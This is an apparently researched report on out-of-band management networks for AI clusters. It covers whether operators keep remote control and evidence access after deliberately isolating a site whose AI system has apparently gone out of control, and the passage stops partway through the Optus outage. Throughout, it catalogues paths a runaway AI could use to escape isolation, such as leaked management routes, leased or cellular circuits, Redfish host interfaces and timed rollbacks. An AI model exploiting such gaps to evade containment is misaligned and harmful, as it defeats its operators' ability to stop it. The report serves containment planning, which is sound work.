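# Out-of-band management networks and operator access when a data center is deliberately isolated

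## How operators reach servers when the ordinary network is down

Out-of-band management means controlling computers and network equipment over ports and links other than those that carry their ordinary traffic. Data center staff use it to restart a frozen server, repair a switch after a configuration mistake has locked everyone out, or install an operating system on a machine that has none. In-band management, the everyday alternative, runs over the same network as ordinary traffic and fails when that network fails.

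Suppose a company keeps a cluster of AI servers several hundred kilometers from the office where its engineers work. The engineers come to believe that an AI system on the cluster is out of control, and they have the site's outside links cut. The building still has electricity, so the servers and their software keep running, but the engineers' screens go blank because their data came over those links. The engineers still want to know what the machines are doing, stop some or all of them, and eventually bring the site back. There may be a few technicians in the building, or nobody there who knows the cluster.

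Deliberate isolation means cutting a site's links to outside networks while the site keeps power. For engineers, it resembles an outage. *Navigating Infrastructure Outages* (Toonk, 2024), a network engineer's account of two decades of such incidents, calls losing management access a nightmare scenario because staff can neither diagnose nor repair a device, and often cannot even shut it down, so minutes of disruption become many hours. A link that still works is useful in either case, but during an isolation it may also be a gap in the isolation.

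### Two networks in one building

The production network carries a site's ordinary work and its customers' traffic. In an AI cluster, the edge uplink connects this network to the owner's wider network and to the internet. The management network connects the management ports of servers, switches, power equipment and storage.

Out-of-band management networks vary greatly in how separate they are from the operational network. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), describes out-of-band management as an alternate communication path and applies the term to anything from virtual tunnels over the operational network's own connections to a physically segmented infrastructure. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or routers, while logically separate networks share equipment and are kept apart only by its configuration.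 Both arrangements count as out-of-band management, so an operator's claim to have it is little evidence of what will still work after the operational network is cut.

Official advice leans toward physical separation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* calls for a management network that is physically separate from operational traffic and does not allow management connections from one managed device to another. Cisco's design guide *Out of band best practices* (2025) likewise recommends that management traffic never cross the devices it controls. But it also suggests isolating management traffic with a separate routing table inside a router, and using the last ordinary port on any device that lacks a management port. Both are forms of logical separation, and some AI clusters share wiring in similar ways.

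Even with separate switches, the production network and the management path can fail together if both need the same login server, cable duct or telephone company. These shared dependencies are hard to see on a network diagram, which is one reason Cisco advises operators to fail over the management network on purpose at least once a year.

### The equipment, from the server outward

The innermost part is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's board. It manages the host, the main server that runs the workload. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) defines BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and firmware and allow remote control "even when the system is shut down". According to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*, the server must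 still be connected to a live power outlet.

Through the BMC an operator can

- turn the host on or off, and read its temperatures, voltages and fan speeds;
- see the host's screen and type on its keyboard from a distance, or use its text-only console;
- attach a virtual disk, so that the host treats a remote disk image as a CD or USB drive in one of its own ports and can start up from it;
- replace firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware.

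NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes modern data centers as dependent on these controllers, though its main subject is their security flaws. The controllers' functions sit beneath the host's operating system, so they work even when that system has crashed or when an intruder or a misbehaving program has taken it over.

Operators commonly send commands to BMCs using one of two standards, the older Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) or Redfish. IPMI's promoters, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NEC and Intel, announced in Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) that they planned no further updates, and pointed buyers to more modern interfaces such as Redfish. The announcement did not change existing IPMI equipment, so an operator with servers of mixed age may need both. DMTF, a not-for-profit association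 of equipment makers and other industry members, develops Redfish. Redfish commands are web requests containing short structured text, which makes it easy to write a script that sends commands to thousands of servers. The standard is still growing. DMTF (2025) reported that the July 2025 release added eight schemas, or data definitions, and updated 36 others.

Two servers at an isolated site can both support Redfish but accept different commands, because many of the standard's elements are optional. Redfish also covers equipment other than servers. DMTF's *Redfish Schema Index* includes definitions for electrical outlets, floor-level power distribution, network switches, coolant pumps and leak detectors, so anyone who controls the management network may also control the cooling system.

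Network equipment usually also has a serial port, which carries plain text and needs no working network configuration on the device. A console server gives remote access to the serial ports of many machines. Cisco ranks this as the third option, after in-band access and the management port. Older installations attached a telephone modem instead, and *Network Management Security Guidance at a Glance*, a US defense document, describes this kind of direct dial-up access. Because the modem's line runs through the telephone system, a person who unplugs the site's data links could well forget it and leave it connected.

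Remotely switched power distribution units are strips of outlets in the rack that an operator can turn off over the network. They give the operator less control than a baseboard management controller (BMC), but they work even if the BMC has hung. Turning off a server's outlets also shuts down its BMC, so the operator can no longer monitor the server.

Management switches collect the cables from all these ports, and management routers connect the switches to other sites. Cisco recommends two of each per site, each with two power supplies on separate feeds. It also recommends placing them in a different row of racks from the production equipment where feasible. Operators must enter this network through a jump host, a hardened computer that can record what they do there. Engineers working from home first connect to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that ends at a gateway the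 company controls.

The last part is the management network's outside link, which varies most between designs. It can run over the company's own long-distance backbone, but then a cut to the backbone stops both management and production traffic. It can also use a leased circuit from a separate carrier. Another option is a cellular connection, which Cisco recommends for large sites in case of catastrophic failure. A satellite terminal can serve the same purpose where cellular coverage is poor.

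Cisco's guide calls for management networks to be "air-gapped", meaning physically and logically separate from outside networks, and forbids reaching them over a public network. But it also recommends VPN access for remote staff and cellular links that may use public carriers, with the software that controls those links running in a public cloud. Encryption and firewalls can reconcile these recommendations easily enough in ordinary operations. When a site is isolated, however, its operators have to choose between keeping the cellular link, which leaves the site connected to an outside network, and cutting it, which means engineers can't use it to reach the servers.

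### One power-off command, followed from laptop to server

Suppose an engineer at home wants to turn off one server. The company keeps its VPN gateway, jump host, login directory and name server at an operations center in the engineer's city, and a leased circuit connects that center to the site's management router.

1. The laptop looks up the VPN gateway's name and connects to it over the home internet line. The gateway checks the engineer's password against the login directory and requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Certificates and many one-time codes are valid only for set periods, so the clocks at both ends must roughly agree.
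2. From the VPN the engineer logs in to the jump host, which again needs the directory and usually the second factor.
3. The jump host looks up the name of the server's BMC to find its network address. Cisco advises fixed addresses for managed devices, so a printed list can replace this service.
4. The request leaves the operations center through a firewall and a management router, crosses the leased circuit, and passes through the site's management router and a management switch to the BMC's port. Every device on the way must have a rule that admits traffic from the jump host.
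5. The BMC and the jump host set up an encrypted session. The BMC then checks the engineer's account, either on its own list or through a remote directory, which Redfish calls an external account provider.
6. The engineer sends the command. *Computersystem resource definitions of iLO 6 v1.69*, the reference for one family of Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers, shows how small it is: a web request to the server's reset address, with one field, ResetType, that names the action.
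7. The BMC carries out the action on the host and, still running on standby power, reports the host's new state.

The action in step 6 can be ForceOff or GracefulShutdown. As DMTF defines them, ForceOff starts immediately, while GracefulShutdown first lets the host's operating system end its processes and close its connections. GracefulShutdown therefore depends on the host's software responding correctly. If that software is the reason for the isolation, ForceOff is safer.

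Now cut the site's links. The result depends on which links go.

| Link or service | Only the production links go | Every outside link goes |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, VPN gateway, jump host | Work | Work, but lead nowhere |
| Leased circuit to the site | Works, if it shares no equipment with the production links | Fails |
| Site's management router, switches and BMC ports | Work | Work for people in the building |
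| BMC's check of a directory account | Works, if the path to the directory uses the leased circuit | Fails |
| BMC's check of a local account | Works | Works |
| Site's clock | Keeps time, if its source is on the management side | Drifts slowly, unless the site has its own source |
| The power-off itself | Works | Works once a command arrives |

The wider cut removes a single link, but the remote engineer loses all access. Almost all the equipment inside the building still works, and a technician with a laptop could in principle send the same command from beside the rack. Ordinary security settings may prevent this. Cisco recommends that operators shut down unused switch ports, consider admitting only known hardware addresses, and restrict access to managed devices to known internal and VPN addresses. All three measures would block a laptop that nobody had registered beforehand. The technician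 also needs the password for a local account on the BMC, and cannot reach a password vault at the operations center.

If the VPN gateway and jump host were in the isolated building and took connections over the edge uplink, the narrower cut would stop the engineer at step 1, even though the leased circuit still worked. Isolation can also cut off supporting services such as login and logging. Cisco recommends that these services be dedicated to the management network or reachable within it, and that devices fall back to local accounts when the second-factor service is unreachable. This is good advice for an outage, but a management network spans many sites, so an operator could follow it fully and still leave an isolated building without a login server because the server is in another city.

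### What operators need during an isolation

Operators first need to see the state of the machines. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) supply power states, temperatures, hardware logs and console screens independently of the host, though their data shows little about what a program is computing. People on site can collect all of this from a workstation on the management network. A remote path is needed when the people who can interpret the readings are elsewhere, which is likely when a small crew maintains the cluster. In principle, the readings only have to travel outward, so they could pass through a data diode, a device that physically restricts data to one direction.

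Those readings may lead the engineers to stop particular jobs and leave the rest of the cluster running. BMCs are poor tools for this because they act on whole servers. The usual tool is the job scheduler. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (Allen, Jacobsen and Roman, 2020) places it on "service nodes", which are separate from the computing servers and also run the cluster's clock, login and address services. These nodes are normally in the same building, so someone on site with the right account can still use them after the outside connection is cut. But they are also part of the production side, so a runaway system may already have reached them. An operator who doesn't trust the scheduler has to cut power to the servers instead.

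Cutting power requires remote access less than any other task does, because a person in the building can open a breaker without a login server or clock. Remote access is faster and more selective. A script can turn off two thousand chosen servers and leave storage and cooling running, while a breaker cuts power to everything it feeds. To find the right breaker, the technician may need to telephone an engineer, and at many offices the telephones share the data network. The NSA's *Operating on a Compromised Network* (2014) advises using phones or fax on a separate network for the most critical conversations. An isolated site needs the same arrangement because phones that share the data network can fail when it is down.

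Cutting power can destroy evidence, because the memory of a running node may be the only record of what an AI system was doing. Compute nodes in large clusters are generally stateless, according to Allen and colleagues. Some have disks whose contents staff can rebuild at any time, and the others lose everything when they are turned off. Redfish defines some gentler commands. One sends a diagnostic interrupt, which halts normal work and triggers diagnostic actions; another writes the machine's state to disk before power-off; a third pauses execution with the power still on, though DMTF notes that this is typically a feature of virtual machines. None is certain to be available on a given server, a node without a disk has nowhere local to write its state, and the diagnostic actions may depend on the software under suspicion. Capturing evidence requires access to the machines but not a link out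 of the building, so specialists can travel to the site and do it there if the servers are still on when they arrive.

The last need is to reconnect safely, which starts before any network link comes back. Each server has a setting for what it does when power returns, and DMTF defines three values: always on, always off, or return to the last state. If a technician cuts power to a rack of running servers at the breaker, closing the breaker again starts every server set to "always on" or "last state", whether or not anyone has decided what it should run. Turning the servers off through their BMCs before opening the breaker prevents this for "last state" but not for "always on". Stateless nodes load their operating system over the network from the service nodes when they start, so staff have to check the service nodes before anything else starts.

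A related risk is that an automatic rollback could reconnect a site that was deliberately isolated. Toonk recommends a feature of Juniper routers that undoes a configuration change after a set time, ten minutes in the example, unless the engineer confirms it. This restores access for engineers who lock themselves out by mistake. But if an engineer used it while disabling a site's uplinks remotely and lost access as a result, they could not confirm the change, and the site would be back online after ten minutes.

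Restoring the links requires people at both ends, since someone outside has to accept the site's traffic again. The work is also long and skilled. Of the five tasks, a lack of remote access would probably hamper this one the most, though the engineers have time to travel at that stage.

A remote path is rarely indispensable if capable people, working passwords and a prepared workstation are already in the building. Where they are missing, remote engineers will want the path kept open, which carries a risk because a route that lets them reach every machine beneath its operating system carries traffic both ways. The Redfish standard defines a connection between software on the host and the management service, and another that lets a service behind a firewall open a connection to a client outside it. Both are optional and have ordinary uses, but they mean that the management network is not inherently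 out of the host's reach.

Whether operators can keep this access therefore depends on whether the path still works after the data center is isolated, and whether it becomes a way around the isolation. No public report describes the deliberate isolation of a large AI data center, so the evidence has to come indirectly from published cluster designs, accidental outages, planned disconnections, security research on BMCs and tests of AI agents.

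## What published designs for AI clusters provide

Makers of AI servers publish reference designs, which set out the equipment a buyer needs for a cluster and how to connect it. NVIDIA's design, the DGX SuperPOD, is for clusters of hundreds or thousands of NVIDIA servers. One version uses the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of an AI system's computing. Its management network reaches nearly every device in the cluster, but management traffic leaves the cluster over the same links as production traffic.

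### One set of switches for two networks

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the networking chapter of the B300 design, describes a compute fabric, which links the GPUs to one another, and a storage fabric, which links the servers to fast storage. Another fabric, built from Ethernet switches, carries the in-band and out-of-band networks. The in-band network connects the software that manages the cluster, lets users reach the job scheduler, and links the cluster to outside services such as code repositories. These uses make it part of the production network, although NVIDIA calls it a management network.

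The out-of-band network connects the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and the management ports of switches, storage, management servers and rack power units. It also connects a second set of BMCs on the servers' BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processors. In the related GB300 racks, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, a host's traffic to storage and the outside passes first through software on this card. An operator who controls the card could in principle cut one server off from storage and the outside while leaving it running.

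Each management port connects to a small switch that serves only the out-of-band network. NVIDIA connects these switches to the spine, the larger switches that join the racks together. The in-band network uses the same spine, so the two networks are physically separate only below it. Apart from any dedicated storage or compute fabric, all Ethernet traffic runs over "a common physical network".

VXLAN (Virtual Extensible LAN) and EVPN (Ethernet Virtual Private Network) keep the traffic apart there. VXLAN wraps each packet in another packet that carries a network number. The switch where the packet enters adds the wrapper, and the spine forwards it by the outer address alone. The switch at the far end removes the wrapper and delivers the contents only to ports on the numbered network. In NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design* for GB200 and GB300 systems, the out-of-band network has the number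 10010 and the in-band network 200100. With EVPN, each switch advertises which addresses it can reach on which numbered network, so the other switches can send wrapped packets to the right place. The switches exchange this information using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet providers also use to exchange routes.

This separation is logical, so it depends on every switch having the right numbers on the right ports, and it does not keep the management network running if the spine goes down.

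For the edge uplink, NVIDIA recommends at least two links of 100 gigabits per second to the customer's network. The cluster announces routes to both the in-band and the out-of-band network over these links. NVIDIA (2025) published another version of the B300 design, with an Ethernet compute fabric, on May 29, 2025. Its networking chapter, also titled *Network Fabrics*, specifies the same shared fabric and edge links.

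### Cutting the edge links

If the owner has built the B300 design as published, with no other outside link, and someone unplugs both edge links, the owner's routers stop receiving announcements from the cluster and drop their routes to it. A remote operator loses access to the scheduler and cluster-management software on the in-band network and, at the same moment, to every BMC, power unit and switch port on the out-of-band network. The second link is a backup in case the first fails, so it doesn't help here, because anyone isolating the site would unplug both.

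Much less changes inside the building. The head nodes, the servers that run the management software, can still reach the BMCs through the spine. Someone at a head node who has a working account can list the servers, stop jobs and turn machines off. The GPUs keep computing because the compute fabric does not use the edge links.

The people on site may still run into a few problems:

- **Storage.** NVIDIA expects the customer to provide storage for home directories and configuration files. NVIDIA (2025), in its design for GB200 systems, notes that customers often use file servers they already have. If those servers are in another building, the cut takes away files that the management software may need.
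- **Clocks.** The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Appendix* to a network configuration guide point the Ethernet switches to a public time server on the internet. A buyer who kept that setting would find the switches' clocks drifting during an isolation.
- **Power commands.** NVIDIA's *Network Deployment*, a guide to the smaller BasePOD clusters, lets head nodes reach the BMCs either directly or "via customer network". With the second option, a power-off command to a server in the same room goes out through the customer's network and comes back, so a cut at the edge could stop it.
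- **Cooling.** The GB200 design also routes the connection to the building management system, which oversees cooling and power, through the customer edge. The cooling plant would presumably keep running on its own controls, but the cluster's software would lose contact with it.

All four would be less of a problem if the owner cut the links at the site boundary, leaving the file servers, a clock and the building management system inside.

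After the edge cut, a leased circuit from another carrier, ending at a router on the out-of-band network, would give the remote operator access again to power control, consoles and the rack power units. In NVIDIA's sample cabling list, the head nodes also connect to an out-of-band switch, so the operator may be able to log in to a head node and use the scheduler. One modest circuit could therefore restore most of the access lost in the cut, but it would also weaken the isolation. The head nodes are on both networks, and a program that had taken over a head node could try to use the circuit to get out.

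### Losing or misconfiguring the shared switches

The leased circuit helps much less if the spine itself is down. The GB200 design has two spine switches for each group of eight racks, so one broken switch is not enough to take the spine down, but a faulty software update or a wrong setting sent to every switch could. Staff might also shut the spine down deliberately to stop servers from communicating with each other.

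Each small management switch would then still connect the ports below it, but the switches in different racks would no longer be connected to each other. The remote operator could reach only the equipment on the switch where the leased circuit comes in. A technician in the building would have to carry a laptop from rack to rack or use serial ports. The GPUs could still exchange data because the compute fabric has its own switches, so an AI workload might keep running across the whole cluster for some time after its operators had lost both of the networks they use to control it.

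A separate spine for the management network removes this problem but not every shared dependency. NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup* describes a tool that generates the settings for both the in-band and out-of-band switches from the same cabling list, rack inventories and file of site addresses. A mistake in the address file could reach both networks even if their hardware is separate.

Misconfiguration can also join networks that should be separate. If a port is given the wrong network number, its device ends up on the wrong network. The GB200 design deliberately passes routes "leaked" from the out-of-band network to the customer's edge, alongside the in-band routes. If the customer's edge router has routes to both networks and no firewall rule blocks the traffic, a server on the in-band network could reach a BMC through that router. Cutting the edge links would close this path.

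The BasePOD's example configuration routes traffic between the in-band and out-of-band networks on the in-band switches, so that the head nodes can control the BMCs. It also puts all the BMCs on a single network segment, and nothing in the example stops them from contacting each other. Cisco's *NextGen Out-of-Band Data Center Management Network with EVPN VXLAN* (2022) shows how to block such traffic at each port, on the ground that servers' management addresses don't need to communicate with each other.

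### Counting the ports

Newer NVIDIA racks show how large a management network can become. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 servers, called compute trays, and has 9 switch trays that link the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists two BlueField cards in each compute tray. Each switch tray has one BMC port and two other management ports, and each of the rack's eight power shelves has one BMC port. The GB300 version has one BlueField card per compute tray. The count below assumes that the ports on its switch trays and power shelves match the GB200's, and that the owner connects every port.

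| Management ports | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays, server BMCs | 18 | 18 |
| Compute trays, BlueField BMCs | 36 | 18 |
| Switch trays, BMCs | 9 | 9 |
| Switch trays, other management ports | 18 | 18 |
| Power shelves | 8 | 8 |
| **Total per rack** | **89** | **71** |
| **Total for 100,000 GPUs (1,389 racks)** | **123,621** | **98,619** |

The GB200 total just fits the two 48-port management switches in each rack. Equipment outside the GPU racks needs more ports. In Cisco's (2026) GB300 design for cloud companies, the version with 36,864 GPUs needs 1,280 management connections for storage and management servers, and each of its approximately 4,700 network switches has its own management port. By the count above, the GPU racks in that cluster would have about 36,000 ports. Rack power distribution units, used in the racks without power shelves, would add more.

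At this scale, staff would in practice have to isolate the management network at the spine or the site's outside links, because disconnecting it port by port would take too long. At ten seconds a cable, one person working continuously would need about two weeks to unplug all 123,621 cables. Cisco's cloud design has two uplinks from the management switches in each rack, or 2,778 for the whole site, and unplugging those would still take nearly eight hours. Cutting the network at the spine or the outside links works only if staff know every link that leaves from there.

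The two management switches in a GB300 rack draw power from the same internal supply as the servers. Cutting power to the whole rack therefore turns off the switches too, and remote staff can no longer monitor anything in it. Following Cisco's general advice on power feeds and placement would avoid this, but the GB300 rack comes with its switches built in.

### What the GPUs lose when the management network goes

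Cutting the management network also disrupts management of the cluster's internal networks. In most SuperPOD versions the compute fabric uses InfiniBand, a type of fast network in which a central program calculates the routes and loads them into each switch. NVIDIA specifies that the out-of-band network is used to manage this fabric and, in the GB200 design, also NVLink, the links between GPUs within a rack.

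If the out-of-band network were cut, running jobs would probably continue at first, since the switches keep the routes they already have. Staff would lose at least some of their ability to see failing links and change the fabric's settings, but it is unclear how much. In the B300 design, the servers that run NVIDIA's fabric management software also connect directly to the InfiniBand switches, so route calculation may continue without the out-of-band network. NVIDIA does not specify which functions use which connection.

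A team trying to contain an AI system can close the management network to remove a possible route out. But the team would then lose control of the compute fabric, and controlling the fabric is one of the few ways to separate groups of GPUs without turning them off.

### Designs with a separate way out

NVIDIA (2026) changed the outside links in its design for Rubin NVL8 systems, published on April 20, 2026, so that the customer provides a main uplink and a second one "for management purposes only". The design's *Network Fabrics* chapter describes the second uplink as a parallel path for management and disaster recovery. The design also adds a pair of spine switches for the out-of-band network. An owner who builds it this way can cut the main uplink and keep the management uplink.

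It is less clear how separate the two networks are inside the cluster. NVIDIA calls the out-of-band network physically and logically isolated, but the same chapter describes the new spine switches as an extension of the Ethernet fabric and has storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic sharing a common physical network under VXLAN. That wording may be left over from earlier versions. A buyer would need the cabling plan to be sure.

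In the Rubin design, only the main uplink carries the default route, which is the path traffic takes when no more specific route exists. This would help with containment, because cutting the main uplink would leave software in the cluster with no route to arbitrary internet addresses. The software could still try any address that the owner's network announces over the management uplink, so the protection depends on those announcements and the firewall behind them.

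Cisco's November 2025 guidance is stricter than any of these NVIDIA designs. Cisco calls for keeping management traffic off the devices being managed and for giving each management router at least two physically diverse connections to other sites. It also discourages carrying management traffic over layer 2 and layer 3 virtual private networks, including EVPN, because of concerns about security and complexity. Cisco notes that these recommendations are not validated designs.

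Cisco's own product designs do not always follow its guidance. An August 2026 design for up to 1,152 GPUs in GB300 racks connects the management switches' uplinks to the spine that also carries storage, in-band management and customer traffic (Cisco, 2026). Cisco wrote the design to comply with an NVIDIA reference architecture, which probably explains the difference. The cloud design is closer to the guidance in one respect, because it has dedicated switches to collect the management uplinks from the racks.

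Out-of-band networks' reliance on shared infrastructure did not begin with AI clusters. In its 2022 design, Cisco defined an out-of-band network as physically separate but said that its outside traffic typically goes through a shared data center core. For emergencies, Cisco described a console connection to the serial ports over a separate internet circuit or a cellular link. The design also uses VXLAN inside a dedicated management network to keep groups of devices apart, so the presence of VXLAN does not by itself mean that management and production traffic share switches.

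### How Meta connects its racks

*PON in the Datacenter* (Joseph, 2025), a talk by a Meta network engineering manager, describes a much larger management network, which provides management and console connections to every rack in every Meta data center. It serves more racks than any other Meta network.

The newer version uses passive optical networking, a technology that internet providers use to bring fiber to homes. Central routers send light down a fiber, unpowered splitters divide it among the racks, and a small unit on top of each rack converts the signal for Ethernet and serial ports. The splitters have no settings, so there is less equipment to misconfigure between the routers and the racks. Two routers can serve up to 12 rows of racks. Most equipment has a single management port served by two central units in different locations, one of them on standby. Selected equipment has two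 fully independent paths.

This network has its own fibers and routers inside the data center, so it is much closer to physical separation than the B300 SuperPOD. Meta, whose engineers lost their out-of-band access in a 2021 outage, also worked with its supplier to remove all external dependencies from the software that runs the central routers. These routers need no controller elsewhere, so they should keep working in an isolated building. But new settings still come from company-wide automation and databases, so staff might not be able to make changes in the usual way.

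Joseph's slides do not show the links between this network and the outside, so it is unclear from them whether a remote engineer would keep access after an isolation. The talk dates from June 2025, a month before Meta expected to activate its first production rack on the new system. At that point the system provided at most 32 Ethernet ports per rack, far fewer than the 71 or 89 in an NVL72 rack, though larger units were in development.

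Oxide, a smaller company that sells complete server racks, keeps management traffic off the data network entirely and never lets it leave the rack. Technicians can plug in to ports on the front of the rack's switches. The management network therefore provides no direct route out of the building, but remote operators have to use the rack's control software instead, and they need another connection to reach it.

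### From a reference design to a real site

NVIDIA describes the SuperPOD as a physical twin of its own main research system, so SuperPOD designs are more than proposals, but they are weak evidence about any other site. The GB200 document states that its configurations "must be finalized based on actual design", and NVIDIA's setup guide allows for differences wherever a customer departs from the reference. The GB200 and Rubin designs give switch counts for up to 9,216 GPUs, and Cisco's cloud design stops at 73,728. The owner of a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to extend a published design or draw up a new one.

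The published designs cover outside links least, because everything beyond the edge belongs to the customer. An owner may have connected the cluster's management switches to its own out-of-band network, as NVIDIA's BasePOD guide recommends, or put a firewall between the cluster's in-band and out-of-band networks. The guide also tells installers to have serial connections to the switches before powering them on, and suggests a console server as one way to do this. If that console server has a cellular modem, cutting the links at the edge would leave the cellular connection up.

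## Outages in which operators lost remote access

An accidental outage resembles a deliberate isolation, so it can show whether the management path survives. Public records show what happened to that path in four large outages, at Facebook and at the telephone and internet carriers Rogers in Canada, Optus in Australia and CenturyLink in the United States. In each case, remote access largely failed along with the production network, and staff had to travel to the equipment.

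### Facebook, October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) accidentally disconnected all its data centers from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the company's own long-distance network. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down every connection on it. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

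A safety feature then made the outage worse. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook ran DNS servers at small sites and had set them to stop announcing themselves to the internet if they lost contact with the data centers, since that normally indicates a bad connection. When the backbone went down, every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcements, so the rest of the internet could not find the servers even though they were still running.

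Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centers in the usual way because the network was down. Out-of-band access was also down, and many of their internal tools for handling outages failed because they relied on DNS. The company sent people to the buildings, but security measures slowed them. The sites are hard to enter, and Facebook had made the hardware and routers difficult to modify even with physical access. Medina (2021), who tracked the outage from outside for the monitoring company ThousandEyes, put its length at about seven hours in *Facebook Outage Analysis*.

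A technician at an isolated AI site could meet similar obstacles, such as a locked switch port or a missing local password. Facebook considers its hardening worth the slower recovery, which seems reasonable for a rare accident. The same tradeoff is less clearly right for a site whose owner expects local staff to take over if the outside links fail, unless someone has prepared a workstation and passwords for them.

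Reconnecting the data centers was also risky. Power use at individual sites had dropped by tens of megawatts, and Facebook thought that a sudden return to normal could endanger anything from electrical systems to caches, the temporary stores that reduce repeated requests to its databases. Staff restored the load gradually, drawing on drills in which the company takes whole regions offline, though no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone. Power use presumably fell because users' requests stopped arriving and the servers had less to do. A job that trains an AI model doesn't depend on user requests, so it could continue at full power after an AI cluster's links were cut.

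### What Facebook did not explain

Facebook's account does not explain why out-of-band access failed. When a reporter working on *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* for Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman replied that Facebook had nothing to share beyond its blog post.

Network engineers discussed possible explanations for Facebook's loss of out-of-band access on their mailing lists. Nussbacher (2021) asked whether Facebook was acknowledging that the loss of DNS had broken this access. Metz (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, guessed that staff had no list of addresses for the out-of-band equipment and had expected DNS to supply them. Slabbert (2021), in *Better description of what happened*, suggested that the out-of-band network may have depended on the production network, or that staff may have been unable to log in because the login service needed DNS.

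Another guess was that Facebook had out-of-band links to only a few outward-facing routers in each data center, because a dedicated link to every rack switch would cost too much. The engineer Hauke Lampe suggested this in an exchange with Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*. Those links would help little if a configuration error had removed the routes to everything behind the routers. Nussbacher objected that real out-of-band access does not need those routes and usually runs over a local DSL line or a wireless modem attached to the router. By 2025 Meta had a management network that reached every rack, so the cost was not prohibitive by then, but this does not show whether it had one in 2021.

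Ohta (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, rejected the DNS explanation. Ohta argued that withdrawing the announcements hid the DNS servers from the outside world, but that internal tools should still have been able to reach them. This is a fair point about tools in the same building as a DNS server, but it is weaker for tools elsewhere, which would have needed the backbone to reach one.

The available evidence points toward a network dependency. Facebook blamed DNS for the failure of its internal tools, but described the out-of-band problem separately, as a loss of network access. Medina's measurements show that connection errors began before DNS failed, and that traffic to some of the DNS servers still reached Facebook's edge and was lost there. A missing address list seems too small a problem to hold up such a large engineering team for hours. Still, Medina thought a login service that needed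 DNS could have been the cause, and no public information rules that out.

The remedy depends on why operators lost access. It may be a circuit from another carrier, a printed address list or local accounts on the equipment, but it has to be in place before the outage. Medina noted that moving Facebook's DNS records to an outside provider during its outage would not have been useful, because other computers could have kept using the old records for up to two days.

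In 2019, according to Medina, a maintenance operation shut down all the controllers that direct traffic in one region of Google's network. Engineers could not quickly restart them because their access to the controllers ran over the network that had just failed. The outage lasted about four hours.

Facebook lost access to every data center at once, including any that held shared services. Isolating a single site would disrupt engineers outside it less, because their DNS and login servers would keep working if those servers were in other buildings.

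### Rogers, July 2022

On July 8, 2022, more than 12 million Rogers customers lost mobile and fixed-line service, which took about 26 hours to restore fully. The main source on the outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's report for Canada's telecom regulator. Many passages in the public version are redacted, but it still shows step by step how the management network failed.

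Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core, the central routers that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying the settings of the distribution routers, which link the core to the rest of the network, deleted a filter that limited the routes these routers passed on. The distribution routers then sent the core more routes than its memory could hold, and core equipment began to fail within two minutes. Rogers had not limited how many routes the core routers would accept. No one had tested the change in a laboratory, because an algorithm had lowered its risk rating from high to low after the earlier phases went well.

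Rogers' management network ran over the same core, so remote staff lost access to it when the core crashed. The network operations center had no backup line from another carrier. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and home internet, so they had trouble reaching one another. The times below count from the deletion of the filter.

- After 47 minutes, the incident manager started a conference call.
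- After 2 hours and 7 minutes, staff reached the operations center.
- After nearly 5 hours, Rogers sent other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites so that people there could talk to the emergency team.
- After about 14 hours, engineers identified the cause.
- After 15 hours and 49 minutes, the first recorded group of customers had service again.

Engineers therefore spent more than half of the outage finding the cause. They could not at first read the error logs on the failed routers, and Rogers had made several changes on the same night, any of which might have caused the outage. They concentrated on the core routers, where the damage was, although the fault was in the distribution routers. Once they knew the cause, some customers were back online within about two hours.

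Operators who isolate a site on purpose would not have to search for the cause of the outage, but they would have to work out what the AI system has been doing, and the records they need may be on machines they can no longer reach. The Rogers outage suggests that even expert staff can spend many hours on the wrong equipment without logs.

Rogers staff had trouble reaching one another during the outage, which illustrates why the NSA advises keeping phones for critical conversations on a separate network. Rogers had run drills before the outage without discovering that it had too few outside phone lines or that its operations center had no backup connection.

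### What Rogers built afterwards

Rogers built a management network that is physically and logically separate from the production network, with its own core, distribution and access layers. It also added out-of-band links from other carriers to the routers' console equipment at some locations, though their names and number are redacted. The operations center and other critical sites received backup internet lines from other carriers, and everyone on the incident and crisis teams received a backup means of communication.

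Xona Partners judged these measures satisfactory and recommended adding satellite links. This is good advice for a telephone company, which aims to stay reachable, but each improvement gives an owner who wants to be able to isolate a site something else to disconnect. If a Rogers site had the production network, the management network, the other carrier's link to the consoles and the backup internet line, someone isolating it would have to know about all four and disconnect each one.

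Rogers also improved its automatic rollback of failed changes, though Xona Partners was unsure whether rollback would have helped on July 8. Automatic rollback could undo a deliberate isolation, as could the timed rollback that Toonk recommends.

### Optus, November 2023

At about 4:05 a.m. on November 8, 2023, Optus received changed routing information from an internet exchange belonging to its parent company, Singtel, during a software upgrade there. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, the changes spread through the network and flooded almost 90 routers with more routing information than their preset safety limits allowed. The routers all disconnected themselves from the core to avoid damage. The outage affected about 10.2 million subscribers.

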